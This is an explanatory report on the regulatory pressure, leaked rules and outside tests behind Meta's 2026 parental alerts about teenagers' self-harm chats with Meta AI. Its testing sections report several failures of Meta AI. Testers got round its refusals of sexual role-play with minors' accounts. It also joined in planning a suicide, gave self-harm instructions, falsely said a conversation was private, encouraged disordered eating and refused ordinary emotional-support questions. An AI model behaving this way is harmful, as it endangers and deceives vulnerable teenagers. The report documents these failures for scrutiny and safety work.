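# Regulatory and public pressure on Meta before its July 2026 alerts to parents about teenagers' self-harm conversations with AI

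## Meta's chatbots, teenagers' accounts and the bodies that can act on them

On 16 July 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The origins of the change are open to dispute. In its launch announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, Meta credits its work with parents and experts, but the alerts also followed leaked company rules, government inquiries, lawsuits and new state laws on chatbots.

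### Meta AI and AI characters

Meta runs two kinds of chatbot. One is Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant for answering questions, editing writing and helping with code. It is available in Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and through its own app and website. A teenager might ask it for an easy after-school snack, which is one of the sample requests in Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

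An AI character is a chatbot that plays a persona. Users build one in a tool called AI Studio by choosing its name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline, and can keep it private or publish it for others to talk to. Meta (2024) promoted one called Eat Like You Live There!, by the chef Marc Murphy, which gives travellers tips on local dining customs.

Many of the complaints against Meta concerned AI characters. The July 2026 alerts cover Meta AI, but by then Meta had cut teenagers off from the characters. In October 2025 teenagers could still talk to a limited group of them, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. That month Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised parents a way to block particular characters or turn off one-to-one character chats altogether (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Meta AI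 would stay available to teenagers, with no option for parents to turn it off.

On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its existing AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause applies to anyone who has given Meta a teenager's birthday, and to people who claim to be adults but whom its age-prediction software classifies as teenagers. By mid-2026, Meta's help page for parents listed Meta AI, the chatbot the alerts cover, as the only one open to under-18s. Neither the pause nor the alerts cover teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults.

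### Teen Accounts and parental supervision

Meta places users aged 13 to 17 in Teen Accounts by default, with stricter privacy settings and limits on who can contact them. Meta says that on Facebook and Messenger, teenagers under 16 need a parent's approval to change most of these settings, while 16- and 17-year-olds can change them alone.

The 13+ content setting is the exception, since nobody under 18 can loosen it without a parent. Meta modelled it on cinema ratings for films suitable for viewers aged 13 and over. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the US film industry's trade body, Meta now adds a notice that the association neither rates nor endorses its content. Meta introduced the setting on Instagram in October 2025 and later extended it to Teen Accounts on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger worldwide (*Strengthening Teen Accounts With New Safety Updates on Instagram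 and Facebook*, 2026).

The same setting controls what Meta AI will discuss with a teenager. Meta trains the assistant to refuse, for instance, sexual or romantic conversation and recipes for alcoholic drinks. Meta promises on its help page for parents that the assistant will not engage in conversations about suicide or eating disorders and will point to sources of help "when appropriate". These are design goals, which may differ from how the chatbots behaved when outsiders tested them.

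A parent who finds 13+ too permissive can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which filters more of what a teenager sees on Instagram and removes comments. From July 2026 it also makes Meta AI decline a wider range of requests. Parents turn it on through Instagram's supervision tools, ABC News reported in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). Loosening the default also requires supervision, according to Rodgers (2025), a psychologist whom Meta paid to write *Setting the scene*, a guide for parents.

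Parental supervision links a parent's account to a teenager's and is off until both agree to it. The parent can send an invitation or the teenager can send a request, and the other has to accept. According to Meta's *Set up supervision*, an invitation lapses after seven days, and only one parent can supervise a given teenager. Either side can end supervision at any time. Meta then notifies the other, according to its *Remove supervision*, and a teenager who leaves has 24 hours to reverse the decision. Alerts require this link, so a teenager can prevent them by refusing supervision or ending it later.

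Before July 2026, the older supervision tools let a parent set time limits, schedule breaks and see whom the teenager had chatted with over the past seven days, but did not let the parent read the messages.

In April 2026, Meta began showing parents a list of the topics their teenager had raised with Meta AI in the past week (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). The feature launched first in the US, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil. Parents see up to ten broad headings, such as School, Travel or Health and Well-being, but not the teenager's messages or Meta AI's replies. A topic appears even if Meta AI declined to answer. The teenager can see the same list.

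The headings are very broad. When a teenager raises any subject under a heading, Meta displays the heading with every subject under it. Health and Well-being covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so questions about a sprained ankle and about despair would look the same to a parent.

In May, Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) announced a tool that lets parents see the general interests that shape what Instagram recommends to their teenager. It also announced a single dashboard with the controls for several apps.

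Only one of the earlier tools dealt with suicide directly. If a supervised teenager repeatedly searched Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms within a short period, Meta alerted the parent. By June 2026 it had extended these alerts to the European Union, Brazil and India. If the teenager typed the same terms to Meta AI, the parent's dashboard would probably have shown only a general heading. The July alerts notify parents about such conversations if the family has supervision switched on.

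### How many teenagers talk to chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, is the most useful survey of the ages that Teen Accounts cover. It reports on 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom the polling company Ipsos recruited through parents on its standing panel. The teenagers answered online between 25 September and 9 October 2025, and the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Only about half of the parents said that their teenager used chatbots.

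Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, found much higher rates of personal use in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 online from 18 to 26 March 2026, also recruiting them through parents on a panel. Among those who used any AI, 39% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. Since about nine in ten teenagers in the survey used AI, that comes to roughly 35% and 44% of everyone in the two age groups.

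Much of the gap between 12% and 44% comes from wording. A teenager who once complained to a chatbot about a friend has discussed a personal problem, but might not describe that as getting emotional support. The Common Sense survey was also done six months later and asked about all kinds of AI. Pew's figure is the safer estimate of how many teenagers rely on a chatbot for support, and the Common Sense figures are better for estimating how many have ever confided in one. Even so, when asked whom they would go to first about feelings or personal problems, only 5% of the children in the Common Sense survey chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

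A more famous figure, Common Sense Media's July 2025 finding that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, is weak evidence about how many use chatbots for company. It came from a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, conducted that April and May. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explained that the survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition included ChatGPT as well as apps built for companionship. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers might have confused companions with general chatbots, which would inflate the result.

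The newest Common Sense figures on AI chatbot use of any kind come from a separate survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of teenagers have used AI chatbots in their free time, and 47% do so at least weekly.

The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that those who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, cautioned that the data cannot show whether chatbots worsen distress or distressed students seek out chatbots. Either way, the teenagers whom alerts are meant to identify seem to be overrepresented among those who confide in a chatbot.

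Meta AI was the third most used chatbot among teenagers surveyed by Pew, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). When Common Sense Media asked young AI users which product they used most, only 2% named one from a social media company, a group that included Meta, Grok and Snapchat.

### What public bodies can compel

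Much of the pressure on Meta came in letters, which a company may lawfully ignore. Other demands were legally binding because of who made them and the powers they used.

**Congress** is most powerful when it legislates. A federal statute could require every chatbot operator to notify parents, but it would need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses. If a company refuses, the chamber can vote to hold it in contempt, but enforcement then generally depends on prosecutors or a court. No committee can fine Meta or order it to redesign a product. A letter from senators has no legal force, however many sign it.

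**The Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) enforces a general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It can send a company a 6(b) order, which requires written answers for a study and does not imply wrongdoing. If it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. Companies must answer both, and the commission can go to court if they refuse. To change how a company behaves, it has to bring a case or negotiate a settlement, and its settlement orders commonly last 20 years. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but it can seek penalties for violations of an existing order or certain specific rules. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. The best-known federal rule on children's data covers only those under 13, so it does not protect the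 teenagers in Teen Accounts.

**State attorneys general** are the chief legal officers of the US states, and they enforce state consumer protection laws that often resemble the federal ban. Most can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In court they can seek an injunction, repayment to consumers and civil penalties. States often count penalties per violation, so penalties capped at a few thousand dollars each can total hundreds of millions when a product has many young users. A settlement may take the form of a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A joint letter from dozens of attorneys general is not binding, but every signatory can sue.

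**Courts** act only on cases that others bring. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can obtain the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath, and the public has learned much of what it knows about technology companies this way. At the end, a court can award money to an injured family, impose penalties that a state has sought, or order a company to change its conduct and hold it in contempt if it doesn't comply. An appeal can delay or undo any of this. A complaint contains allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's account of the facts proves true.

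**Foreign online-safety regulators** can often act without first winning a lawsuit. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can demand information and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to restrict access to a service. As originally passed, the act mainly covered search engines and services on which users share content with each other, so it was unclear how far it applied to private conversations with a chatbot. Australia's eSafety Commissioner can require companies to report on their safety measures and can enforce industry codes, and courts can impose penalties of up to roughly A$50 million. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission can demand information, make a company's promises binding and fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Each regulator's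 authority covers services offered in its territory, but a company may find it simpler to make one change everywhere.

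## How the July 2026 parental alerts work

Meta developed the July alerts from a simpler feature for Instagram searches, which it had announced in February. The search feature only has to count how often a teenager types certain terms. Conversations are harder to judge, so Meta built new detection software and has a person check each case before alerting a parent.

### The search alerts of February 2026

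Instagram already blocked results for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm and directed people to helplines instead. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), published on 26 February, listed the searches that, if repeated, would also trigger an alert to a supervising parent: phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to hurt themselves, and plain words such as "suicide". Meta set the threshold at "a few searches" but, as CBS News noted, did not give a number.

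Meta chose the threshold after studying how people search on Instagram and consulting its advisory group on suicide and self-harm. It worried that unnecessary alerts would make the feature less useful, but it erred on the side of caution and accepted that some parents would receive alerts without real cause.

Meta sends the alert to the parent by email, text or WhatsApp, depending on the contact details it has, and as a notification in the app. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message about the repeated searches, with an option to read experts' advice on how to talk to the teenager.

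In the same post, Meta promised to introduce similar alerts later that year for conversations with its AI. It was still developing them in April, when it launched the weekly list of topics. OpenAI had announced its own parental notifications the year before, according to ABC News.

### From a teenager's message to a parent's phone

When a teenager tells Meta AI something that suggests they are thinking about suicide, the chatbot should give them crisis helplines and encourage them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counsellor. Meta AI already did this before July, whether or not a parent supervised the teenager's Instagram account.

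Meta's 16 July announcement, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*, describes a new, dedicated AI system that identifies conversations in which a teenager may be at risk. Meta worked out the warning signs with parents and experts. It has published one example, a teenager who makes a clear reference to hurting themselves, "even if that reference is subtle". This is hard to apply because subtle references are often unclear, but it suggests that Meta wants the system to catch more than a fixed list of words.

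If the software flags a conversation, a person reviews it before Meta alerts the parent. Meta's rule is to send an alert when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Engadget's *Meta will alert parents if their teens discuss self harm* took this to mean ambiguous to the human reviewer. On that reading, a reviewer withholds an alert only when the conversation looks clearly harmless.

Reviewers check only the conversations that the software has flagged, so they can remove false alarms but can't catch conversations the software missed. Manual review may also be temporary. Meta promised it "as we continue to improve our detection", wording that would allow automatic alerts once the company trusts the software.

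If the reviewer approves the alert, the mother receives a notice and expert advice on how to raise the subject. The notice leaves out the girl's exact message, according to a CNET report cited in *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026). Parents cannot see the full conversation either, according to *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (ConnectSafely, 2026). ConnectSafely is an online-safety organisation. Its chief executive, Larry Magid, advocated for the alerts and praises them in Meta's announcement for balancing privacy and safety.

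Leaving the girl's message out of the alert protects her privacy, but it also makes the ambiguity rule harder on her mother. When a reviewer who has read the chat cannot tell whether the girl was serious, her mother has to judge without having read it. The headings in the weekly topic list are too broad to help much, so she will have to ask her daughter.

Meta has not published the advice that comes with an alert. The closest public material is a set of conversation starters that Meta developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center for parents who look at the topic list. They include advice to try not to react with alarm if something sensitive comes up. That is sensible for a parent who sees a vague topic heading, but one who has just received a suicide alert may need more specific help, such as how to ask about suicide directly and when to call for emergency care.

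In its July announcement, Meta also did not say how it delivers the alerts or whether it tells the teenager when it has sent one. The search alerts are the most likely guide to the delivery method. Before those began, Meta promised to tell parents and teenagers that they were coming, which is different from telling a teenager that a parent has just received an alert about them.

Outsiders have little information for judging the system. Meta has not disclosed how many alerts it has sent, how many flagged chats its reviewers dismissed, how many dangerous conversations the software missed, or how the reviewers are trained. The most important missing figure may be how long review takes. Meta's description is consistent with a review that takes ten minutes or one that takes until the next afternoon, a difference that matters greatly for a teenager in crisis at night.

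### Three invented conversations

Meta's published rules make it clear whether some conversations should trigger an alert, but they give little help with others. The alerts are meant for cases such as a girl writing that she no longer wants to be alive and has been thinking about ending her life. The software should flag her conversation, the reviewer should have no doubt about it, and the supervising parent should get a notice, though it might not arrive in time.

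Dark jokes are harder to judge. Suppose a boy who has failed a maths test tells Meta AI that he is going to die of embarrassment, and adds a laughing emoji. Software that only matched words might flag him, but a reviewer could dismiss the remark as a figure of speech. If he had written ten minutes earlier that nobody would notice if he disappeared, the joke might be a way of admitting to something real. If the reviewer could not rule that out, Meta would, under its rule, send his father an alert without showing him either message.

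In the last case, a student working on an English essay asks whether Ophelia's death in *Hamlet* was a suicide. She has not mentioned hurting herself, so judging by the only example Meta has published, her question is not grounds for an alert. The chatbot might still decline to answer, because Meta tells parents that the chatbot will not discuss suicide with teenagers.

The older search alerts are cruder. If the same student searched Instagram for "suicide" several times while looking for material, the word alone would count toward an alert, whatever her reason. In a chat, the software and the reviewer can also consider her other messages. But if she went on to ask whether Ophelia had been right, a reviewer might reasonably call her intent ambiguous, and Meta would alert her parents to a question she had asked for an essay.

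### Which families, apps and countries the alerts cover

A teenager without a supervising parent gets only the helplines. In July, parents also had to supervise through Instagram's tools. Families may struggle to set up such tools. Brunskill reports in *Meta rolls out self-harm alerts for teen accounts* that, a week before the launch, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that the parental controls on Facebook and Instagram were too difficult to use.

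The alerts started in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, where the search alerts had also begun. In Australia they cover only 16- and 17-year-olds, according to Brunskill. Since December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to keep younger teenagers from holding accounts.

Meta's announcement specifies the supervision tools that a parent must use, but does not list the apps in which a teenager's conversation with Meta AI could trigger an alert. The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) named Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, the company's virtual-reality platform, as did Vikhyat's *Meta AI can now alert parents when teens discuss self-harm*.

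WhatsApp is missing from both accounts and from Meta's June list of the apps that parents can oversee from its Family Center, which were Instagram, Horizon, Facebook and Messenger. Yet WhatsApp offers Meta AI to users aged 13 and over, as Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* points out. A supervised teenager could therefore probably have the same conversation there without setting off an alert, even though Meta sends search alerts to parents through WhatsApp, among other channels.

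In October, MediaPost's *Meta Expands Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta was bringing supervision to the separate Meta AI app worldwide, so that parents could monitor and restrict what their teenagers do in it. Alerts depend on supervision, so this removes one obstacle to sending them from the app, but it is unclear whether Meta now does so.

On 29 October 2026 Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, reported that the company would also notify parents about conversations with Meta AI. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Interactive* (2026) described a feature spanning Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI. July's lists of apps where a conversation could lead to an alert already included Facebook. The most likely change to the AI alerts in October is therefore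 that parents who supervise a teenager only through Facebook can receive them too.

Meta promised in July to offer the AI alerts to supervising parents everywhere by the end of the year. Its search alerts also expanded in stages. Meta announced a first extension in May and the worldwide release on 13 August, each time adding a dated note to its February post. As of early December, it had added no such note to the July post, and the worldwide release of the AI alerts was still unconfirmed.

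### The other safeguards

Meta announced the alerts together with changes to three other safeguards, which differ in what sets them off and whom they reach.

| Safeguard | What sets it off | What happens | Whom it covers | Status on 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental alert | A Meta AI chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | A person reviews the chat, then Meta notifies the parent | Teenagers under Instagram supervision in four countries | Live |
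| Crisis reply | A teenager suggests in a chat that they may be thinking about suicide or self-harm | Meta AI gives helplines and encourages the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | Teenagers using Meta AI, supervised or not | Already live, with improvements under way |
| Limited Content | A parent switches it on | Meta AI declines a broader range of requests | Teenagers whose parents choose the setting | Newly extended to Meta AI |
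| Emergency referral | Someone seems at imminent risk of suicide | Meta contacts emergency services | Adults and teenagers | Live for Facebook and Instagram posts, in development for Meta AI chats |

**The crisis reply** is the only one of these that offers a distressed teenager help within the conversation itself. Meta sought feedback on it from more than 75 mental health clinicians who specialize in teenagers. They read Meta AI's responses to hundreds of prompts, and Meta asked them whether the responses were appropriate for teenagers, what worked well and what it could improve. In Meta's announcement, Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies in South Korea, praised the review for also examining the wider conversation, the follow-up and different levels of risk.

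Meta gave two examples of the resulting changes. The chatbot should acknowledge a teenager's feelings when it points to sources of help, and it should not end the conversation too abruptly. Both are in tension with the company's promise to parents that Meta AI will not engage with teenagers on suicide. Refusing at the first mention of suicide may leave a teenager feeling rebuffed, but if the chatbot keeps talking, it starts to act as a counsellor. Meta has not published the point at which the chatbot should stop.

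The review is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of clinicians. Meta has not released the prompts, the clinicians' ratings or the share of responses they found unsuitable, and it has not published results from repeating the review with the improved chatbot. The clinicians also assessed what Meta AI tells teenagers, not whether the detection software flags the right conversations. Meta consulted experts on the warning signs too, but it has not described any clinical test of the alerts.

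**Limited Content** is a preventive setting and does not notify anyone. On Instagram, it filters out sensitive material such as mature visuals and self-harm content, according to Engadget. It also makes Meta AI decline additional requests, but Meta has not listed which ones.

A teenager's message can probably trigger an alert even if Meta AI declines to answer it. In February, Meta described the planned alerts as covering a teenager who "attempts to engage" in certain conversations about suicide or self-harm.

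**Emergency referrals** are for cases that cannot wait for a parent to read a notification. When Meta becomes aware of a Facebook or Instagram post that suggests a credible risk of suicide, it alerts the emergency services, who can then check on the person. It made over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the year before the launch. That figure covers only referrals prompted by posts, so it doesn't measure how often people disclose suicidal thoughts to Meta AI. Meta did not report how many of the people referred were teenagers, how many were in danger, or how many received help.

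In July Meta was still building a way to make referrals from Meta AI conversations, for adults as well as teenagers. ConnectSafely noted that Meta had not explained when or how this would start, and Vikhyat also reported that the company had announced no date.

Meta has not explained whether a reviewer who opened a flagged chat in July and found a teenager about to act could call for help or could only approve an alert to the parent. In February the company had promised to keep alerting the emergency services whenever it became aware of anyone at imminent risk of physical harm, and that promise seems to cover such a case.

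## What leaked rules and outside tests showed about Meta's chatbots

In 2025 critics made two complaints about Meta's chatbots. The first, supported by a leaked Meta rulebook, was that Meta let the chatbots hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors. The second, based mainly on what testers saw when they posed as teenagers, was that the chatbots gave bad and sometimes dangerous answers to teenagers who mentioned suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The July 2026 alerts address only the second complaint.

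### Romantic and sexual conversations

The Wall Street Journal began testing Meta's chatbots after learning that Meta staff were worried about them. *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025), published on 26 April, describes hundreds of test conversations that reporters held over several months with Meta AI and with AI characters that users had built. Some test accounts were registered on Instagram with an age of 13. When the tests began in January, Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with those accounts, even if the tester started by stating an age and school grade.

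Meta AI often refused sexual prompts or steered the conversation towards something innocent, such as building a snowman. But the reporters could regularly get past these safeguards by asking it to go back to the earlier scene.

Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its chatbots. A spokesman said the scenario was so manufactured that it was "hypothetical". That is hard to reconcile with an internal note in which a Meta employee had warned that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even if the user claimed to be 13. Meta's objection is stronger on frequency, because reporters who set out to get a sexual response can show that it is possible and how much effort it takes, but not how many teenagers received one.

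People familiar with the decision said the chatbots behaved this way because Meta had loosened its rules. At a hackers' conference in 2023, Meta's chatbot proved harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then complained that the team was too cautious, and the company exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Staff warned that this would expose underage users to sexual conversations. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. This account relies largely on unnamed sources, though the reporters saw the test conversations themselves.

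After The Wall Street Journal shared its findings with Meta, the company built a separate version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teenagers, which would not go beyond kissing in role-play. This limit depended on the age registered to the account. In the newspaper's latest tests, Meta AI still often went along with sexual role-play when a user only said in the chat that they were underage. Instagram was also blocking minors from the AI Studio character builder within days of the article's publication, 404 Media reported.

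Four months later, a leak revealed that Meta's own rules had allowed some of this. On 14 August 2025 Reuters described an internal document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", in a report that Global News published in Canada as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved the standards, and acceptable responses were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

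The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The published wording of that ban leaves out 13- to 17-year-olds, the group now in Teen Accounts, although another passage may have covered them. One approved example involved an eight-year-old, even though Meta bars young children from its platforms. Senator Markey's office raised the standards' use of such examples in a letter to Meta.

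Much of the rest was a similar mix of bans and exceptions. Meta AI was not allowed to use hate speech, but it could write a paragraph demeaning people because of their race. It could not give definitive medical advice, but it could invent a false story about a public figure's health if it added that the story was untrue. None of the passages Reuters published dealt with suicide or self-harm, so the leak is not evidence that Meta had approved the answers testers received on those subjects.

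Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with children. Spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also admitted that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the revised version.

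Stone's explanation could be true, since a company can have a general policy against sexualising children and a detailed manual that contradicts it. But the people who train a chatbot are likely to follow the manual, and because three departments approved it, a simple mistake is harder to believe. The manual is strong evidence of what Meta was willing to tolerate, but it does not show that Meta instructed its chatbots to flirt with children, or how often they did.

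By the end of August, some evidence suggested that the spring changes had helped. Common Sense Media, which tested Meta AI that summer, found it much better than before at filtering sexual content on teenagers' accounts, though explicit role-play sometimes got through. Meta AI also failed to detect danger when the language was less explicit. A tester posing as a 14-year-old described sexual contact with a teacher, and the chatbot asked follow-up questions without suggesting the user tell a trusted adult.

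### The August 2025 tests on suicide and self-harm

The same round of testing produced the best-known evidence for the second complaint. Common Sense Media (2025) released its assessment on 28 August, and The Washington Post covered it the same day. Testers used accounts with teenagers' ages on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app, and the published transcripts come from accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, a group of psychiatrists who study technology and mental health, worked with Common Sense Media on its chatbot testing.

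Robbie Torney, the organisation's senior director of AI programs, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 September that when testers' prompts clearly referred to suicide or self-harm, only about one conversation in five led to an appropriate crisis response (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

The one-in-five figure is hard to weigh because the published assessment does not state how many accounts or conversations it covers. The testers also wrote the prompts and decided what counted as appropriate. However, according to Torney, The Washington Post reviewed the tests and independently corroborated many of the results.

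Some individual failures were serious regardless of the total. Meta AI joined in planning a suicide with a teenager's account and brought the plan up again in later conversations. It also gave instructions for self-harm. In another exchange, a tester said they intended to die immediately, and Meta AI urged them to talk to someone but offered no helpline. The tester then asked whether their conversations were private, and Meta AI said yes. Under the July 2026 rules, a conversation like that should trigger an alert to parents, so the same answer would now mislead a supervised teenager.

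Meta AI helped testers plan extreme diets and recommended weight-loss influencers to accounts that had described clear symptoms of eating disorders. Its memory feature, which stores details about a user for later conversations, worsened the problem. For one test account, it kept a list of the girl's weights and target weights, but not that she loved her sister or liked history class. Meta AI then repeatedly brought up her weight.

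In other cases Meta AI was too restrictive, often telling users of teenagers' accounts that it could not help with ordinary emotional support or questions about friendship and growing up. Common Sense Media blamed keyword filters and urged Meta to replace them with systems that consider context. It also called for human review of sensitive conversations and more parental oversight, both of which resemble parts of the alerts Meta launched 11 months later.

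Common Sense Media rated Meta AI an "unacceptable" risk and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Its Youth AI Safety Institute rates ChatGPT and the teenage version of Gemini one step better, as "high" risk. Common Sense Media is also a campaigning organisation, and it launched a petition against Meta's AI companions along with the results. It discloses that industry helps to fund the institute, which now publishes its ratings. The campaigning and the industry funding are reasons to trust the transcripts more than the overall grade.

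The failures involved both Meta AI and AI characters. Research on other products suggests that characters are generally more dangerous. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as an adolescent in three crises, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. They judged 83% of the assistants' responses appropriate, against 22% of the companions'. Assistants referred the user to a specific source of help in 73% of conversations, and companions did so in 11%. The results are grouped by type of chatbot, so they can't be attributed to Meta, but they suggest that Meta's later pause on characters removed the riskier product.

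### Retests after Meta's changes

Meta repeatedly said it had fixed the problems Common Sense Media found. The organisation's researchers tested again on 12 September 2025, four days before Torney testified, and still got harmful responses. In the example they published, which concerned an eating disorder, Meta AI responded approvingly when a tester on a 14-year-old's account praised misusing a medicine. This shows that the fixes were incomplete, but it is weaker evidence about how Meta AI handled suicide, which Meta may have prioritised.

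Torney also complained about how Meta handled the original findings. Common Sense Media followed its usual practice of sending them to the company two business days before publication, and heard back only from Meta's crisis communications staff. Other AI companies usually replied through their product safety teams.

A broader test followed in November. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media's researchers and the Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teenagers' accounts where the company offered them. The work took four months and thousands of interactions, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025). The testers drew on 13 mental health conditions. In some tests, they sent a single clear message and judged the reply. In others, they held a long conversation in which signs of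 trouble appeared gradually, as the psychiatrists had seen with patients.

All four chatbots had improved significantly in their responses to single messages. When a tester plainly stated a wish to die, they generally responded seriously, gave a helpline and encouraged the user to contact a trusted adult. The organisation reported this improvement for the four products together, so it is hard to compare with the one-in-five figure for Meta AI in August. Still, the organisation had called Meta AI's crisis system "fundamentally broken" in September and now credited it with real progress.

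In long conversations, the chatbots still missed warning signs spread over several messages and were easily distracted. When one tester described a symptom of an eating disorder, Meta AI recognised it and suggested getting help, but it backed down as soon as the tester blamed an upset stomach. Klein reported another conversation in which a tester who showed clear signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) planned to take time off from high school. Meta AI encouraged the idea and asked what the tester would do with the free time.

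Common Sense Media did not assess parental notifications, and Meta's July alerts rely on separate software. But that software has to interpret the same hints and partial statements as the chatbot. If it shares the chatbot's difficulty recognizing gradual disclosure, it will miss many teenagers who never state their intentions outright.

Meta responded to the November report that the testing had come before "important updates" to make its AI safer for teenagers. OpenAI also objected, citing its parental notifications for acute distress among other safeguards. Meta had no comparable notifications for chatbot conversations at the time.

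Meanwhile, Meta was paying for similar tests of its competitors. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, summarising a WIRED investigation, described hundreds of contractors who opened accounts with false under-18 birthdates and sent other companies' chatbots prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. One round in August 2025 included more than 45,000 prompts. Meta defended the project as safety benchmarking, according to eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*. Meta cannot easily dismiss tests with invented teenagers as manipulative when it has run them on that scale itself.

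The most precise figures come from a March 2026 study of five chatbots, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to requests for information that could make an attempt more lethal. Thirteen mental health clinicians had already graded the questions by how dangerous a direct answer would be. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times through its ordinary website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own products, for a total of 30,000 responses. Software separated direct answers from other responses, such as refusals and deflections, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a sample.

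The table shows the share of dangerous questions that each chatbot answered directly on its consumer website, calculated from the study's results for individual questions. The highest risk category had six questions and the next had five.

| Chatbot | Very-high-risk questions answered directly | High-risk questions answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0% | 61% |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.2% | 38% |
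| Grok | 3% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 6% | 41% |
| Gemini | 14% | 85% |

Meta's website chatbot did well on very-high-risk questions, giving one direct answer in 600 attempts. It did less well on high-risk questions, many of which sound like requests for statistics but could help someone choose a method. Through the API, the same Llama model directly answered 17% of the very-high-risk questions and 80% of the high-risk ones, so much of the website's protection seems to come from instructions and filters that Meta adds to the model. Meta does not publish those instructions, and Cantor and colleagues warned that companies can change such safeguards without public notice.

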